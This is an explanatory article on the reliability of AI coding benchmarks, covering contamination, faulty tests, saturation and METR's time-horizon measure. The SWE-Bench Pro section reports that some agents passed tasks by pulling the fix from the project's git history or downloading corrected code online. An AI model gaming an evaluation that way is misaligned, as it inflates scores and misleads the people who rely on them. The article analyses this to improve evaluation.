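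A model can do well on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with many more tests, and still do poorly on LiveCodeBench. Across the models that Jain and colleagues tested, scores on HumanEval+ and on LiveCodeBench's easy problems had a correlation of only 0.72. DeepSeek-Instruct-1.3B scored 60% on HumanEval+ but about 26% on the easy problems. It ranked above Command R+, a model nearly a hundred times its size, on HumanEval+ and far below it on LiveCodeBench.

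The models that did much better on HumanEval+ than on LiveCodeBench were mostly open models that developers had fine-tuned. Base models, which have had only pretraining, and commercial models scored about the same on both benchmarks. LiveCodeBench's problems are different in style and often harder, which could explain lower scores but not why the gap appeared mainly in one group. Something in the fine-tuning data therefore seems to have helped more with short, self-contained functions than with contest problems. The synthetic dataset evol-instruct had a similar effect, and the cause could again be either leakage or practice.

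### A live benchmark that stopped growing

LiveCodeBench grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the sixth release was still the latest in the official repository on 10 July 2026, and its newest problems date from April 2025. For a model with a later training cutoff, LiveCodeBench has no problems newer than its training data, so it is a fixed public benchmark as exposed to leakage as HumanEval.

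LiveCodeBench is also close to saturated. Vals AI runs its own tests of models, and its results page, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), puts Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5% and the top twenty models within four points of each other. The company has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench*, which gathers published scores, lists 93.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, while Vals AI measured 87.5% for both versions of DeepSeek V4 and V4 Pro that it tested. This six-point gap is larger than the differences between most of the leading models, so scores from the two lists should not be mixed. Results depend on the date range, the number of attempts and the limit on how long a model may reason, which evaluators can set differently.

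Leakage cannot account for all of the rise in scores. OpenAI's o4-mini, which has a stated training cutoff of May 2024, scored 82.2% in Vals AI's tests. By that date, 511 of the 1,055 problems had appeared. Even if o4-mini had memorised all of them, it would have needed to solve about 65% of the remaining 544 to reach its score, assuming that Vals AI ran the whole set and weighted all problems equally. GPT-4o, which has an older cutoff, scored 43.4% on the whole set in the same tests.

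The same calculation gives much weaker assurance for newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.5% and has a training cutoff of January 2025, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news report on its release. About 175 problems are newer than that. If the model had memorised all the others, it would have needed to solve only about 30% of these 175 to get its score. For a model with a cutoff after April 2025, the guaranteed minimum is zero because none of the problems are newer. Its LiveCodeBench score therefore can't show that it is better than o4-mini, though it may well be.

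Jain and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty, warning that newer models would have fewer eligible problems. They proposed collecting problems from more contest sites and building a private test set that they would never publish.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), a separate team that included medallists from international programming olympiads, built a harder successor, *LiveCodeBench Pro*. They criticised the original for weak tests and for its many LeetCode problems, which they considered too easy and especially prone to leakage. They also pointed out that using recent problems offers no protection if a model can find published solutions by searching the web during the test.

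LiveCodeBench Pro's first collection has 584 problems, gathered up to 25 April 2025, from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics and similar competitions. It collects each problem during the contest, before solutions appear online, and grades programs with the organisers' own tests. Medallists label each problem by the techniques and type of thinking it requires.

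The benchmark reports an Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess and places models and human contestants together. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals the contestant's rating. In the standard formula, the chance of solving a problem of difficulty d with a rating of r is

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. Even an easy problem typically takes a world-class contestant about 15 minutes.

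| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

The zeros on hard problems, which attracted the most attention, are expected from the models' ratings. o4-mini-high's rating of 2116 placed it in the top 1.5% of human contestants, but by the formula, a contestant with that rating would solve a problem of difficulty 3000 less than 1% of the time. The scores also appear to come from a small sample. All the easy and medium percentages are multiples of 1/71, which suggests that the models were tested on 71 problems at each of those levels, not on the full set of 584. The standard error of o4-mini-high's medium score would then be about six points.

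Among the problem types the medallists labelled, models did best on those that call for well-known techniques, such as standard data structures, for which the training data contains ready-made code. Most did much worse on problems that depend on spotting an unusual property of the task, such as puzzles about who wins a game. Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed programs from o3-mini with 125 from humans of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than the humans did in the logic of its algorithms, and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. So models benefit considerably from having seen a problem's components before, even when the problem itself is new.

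Scores have risen quickly since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a rating of 2887 for that model and 2439 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. At 2887, the formula gives about a one in three chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so such a model should now solve some hard problems. Part of a rise like this may come from changes in the test's rules rather than from better models. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, allowing ten attempts per problem instead of one raised the rating of o4-mini (medium reasoning) from 1793 to 2334.

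## Benchmarks built from real software projects, and the faults found in them

Contest problems like those in LiveCodeBench require a short, complete program and specify exactly what it should do. Professional programmers more often change a few lines in a large existing project, working from an incomplete description of what is wrong. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether models can do this. It is usually run as an agentic benchmark, in which the model takes many steps using tools, such as searching a project's files, editing them and running code.

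### From a bug report to a score

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. It starts with a bug report or request, known as an issue, that the project's developers later resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and has to edit the files so that the function works.

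The benchmark grades the model's patch with the tests that came with the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In the SymPy task, one such test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression. Regression tests, which pass both before and after the developers' fix, catch patches that break something else. The model's patch must pass all the tests, and the model is not shown any of them beforehand.

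Developers write such tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work equally well. In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team hired 93 Python developers to look for this and other faults in 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. The team dropped a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

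This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which the team chose 500 to form SWE-bench Verified. The team kept as many of the longest tasks as possible, but reviewers expected only 45 of the 500 to take an experienced engineer more than an hour. GPT-4o's best score on the new benchmark was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the gain did not come only from a shift towards easier tasks.

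### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected the 138 it did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had material faults in their tests or descriptions.

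In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not mention. One task is to make the diagram generator in pylint, a Python code checker, read type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that does everything the issue describes but gives its helper a different name fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra behaviour, often because the original fix had dealt with several issues at once and the task described only one.

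About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that. SWE-bench Verified was therefore close to saturated even though almost a fifth of its tasks were unsolved. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which would put the highest attainable score near 41%, far below scores that models had already reached.

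The 84% ceiling is uncertain because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, the ceiling would be at least 90%. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

### Signs that models knew the answers

Knowledge of the developers' later changes can let a model pass an almost impossible test. The tests for one task from Django, a web framework, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and a plan to implement it. This detail could have come from Django's release notes, which describe the change, rather than from the benchmark. An experienced Django developer might have known it too. But the task is supposed to measure whether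 a model can work out a fix from the issue and the old code.

OpenAI then looked for leakage more systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Another model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained.

All three models had memorized at least some of the tasks. Given part of a sentence from one Django issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the two lines that the gold patch had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code that another fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and reproduced the changed lines with the correct line numbers.

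These examples show that leakage occurred at three laboratories, but not how extensive it was. OpenAI published one strong example per model and did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. GPT-5 also had the answers while it questioned the models, so it could have revealed some of them, although OpenAI had a model check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI says that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it did not publish an estimate of the effect on scores. Evaluators cannot measure this effect by testing recent models on newer tasks, as they can with LiveCodeBench, because every SWE-bench task predates those models' training cutoffs.

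### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The same leakage probe had found fewer and milder cases there. SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, according to the software company Tessl, and 731 of them are public. The public tasks cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python.

Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these twice. In one review, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task,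 and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in detail | 138 | 286 |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Score for solving every other task | 83.6% | 72.6% or 65.9% |
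| Best score at the time of the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, is higher than a model could get by solving every sound task and no others. The model passed about 587 tasks, which must include at least 56 that the agents' review classed as broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix gets full credit. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). Both counts are too low to explain all the extra passes.

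The other broken tasks have tests that are too strict, or descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the conventions in nearby code, but in other cases a guess is unlikely to work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an OpenLibrary task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two. A model that passes such a test has probably seen the original fix, in training or during the evaluation.

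Models could find fixes during the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that some set-ups restored a project's old files but left its later history in place, where a standard command could retrieve the fix. Agents with internet access could also download the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own tests. The ratings firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes this way. After the firm replaced it with a different benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

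Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the project. CAIS measured 38.3% for GPT-5.4-mini with a plain command line and 50.7% with Codex, a larger gap than separates many competing models.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust. After the first audit, The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of rivals, especially open models. But OpenAI had helped to build SWE-bench Verified, so that audit also discredited its own work. The second audit examined Scale AI's benchmark and coincided with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly.

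Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task in either audit, which prevents outsiders from checking the totals or recalculating scores on the sound tasks alone. The leakage findings do have some independent support. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic reported, in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, that its own checks for memorisation had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

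### Private tests and expert authors

OpenAI has called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, and has favoured keeping tasks private. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined whether such choices delay saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They use "saturated" in the usual sense, but call a benchmark "stagnated" if the top models' scores are indistinguishable and still far below the attainable maximum.

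To measure this, they divide the gap between the first and fifth highest scores, s₁ and s₅, by the standard error of the difference, SE. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. In the study, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

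That count depends heavily on how the team calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. A benchmark with 500 tasks is therefore treated as if it had about 22. At scores around 80%, such a benchmark reaches an index of 0.7 when the top five models are within seven points of each other. With the usual formula, they would have to be within one and a half points. When the team tried the usual formula, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less secure than the ranking.

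Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, but the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Saturation is also an indirect test of secrecy, since models can saturate a private benchmark simply by getting better at its tasks. Secrecy can still make scores more trustworthy before that happens.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Larger ones tended to be less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a benchmark has more items. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, so the evidence that expert authorship helps is somewhat better than the evidence that secrecy does. However, the groups also differed in age, and the study could not establish cause.

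### Grading by maintainers' standards

Even perfect tests would check only what a program does. Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, also care whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, citing code quality and broken conventions.

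FrontierCode is designed to grade patches as a maintainer would. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a list of weighted criteria, some of them blocking. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total, so a score of 45% does not mean that a model solved 45% of the tasks.

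Some of FrontierCode's criteria deliberately cover requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a good patch should fix both. SWE-bench's auditors treated unstated requirements as faults, but theirs were details a competent developer couldn't work out from the project, such as the name of pylint's helper function. Including requirements that can be inferred makes FrontierCode more realistic, but also more dependent on its designers' judgement of what is reasonable to expect.

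The developers' reference solutions differ from the projects' original fixes in 80% of tasks, which should make a memorised fix less useful. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Scores for the eight models in Cognition's comparison spanned 28 points, compared with 11 on the previous version. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people judge such tools. The spread makes the benchmark useful for now, but each task takes so much expert work that replacing the benchmark when scores rise will be expensive.

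### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports its results as a length of time instead of a percentage. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person three hours. If β is 2, it has the same chance on six-hour tasks.

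The time scale has no upper limit, so METR can add longer tasks without starting a new series of scores. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast but becoming harder to measure. Before METR updated its plot, the doubling time was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than earlier ones, and more open-ended work.

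A benchmark of this kind can still run out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described METR's previous task set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon on it was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the results lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

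The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts.

However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

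Longer tasks are also expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Some tasks have no checkable answer, so someone has to judge the result. Kinniment and colleagues included some of these in their November update, and Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at them than at coding. In one of its two examples, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models through trial and error on coding and maths, where a program can check each answer, but have no similarly easy way to check whether a research idea is good.

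Time horizons may also be shorter on everyday work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation method, and the companies' tasks also differ from METR's.
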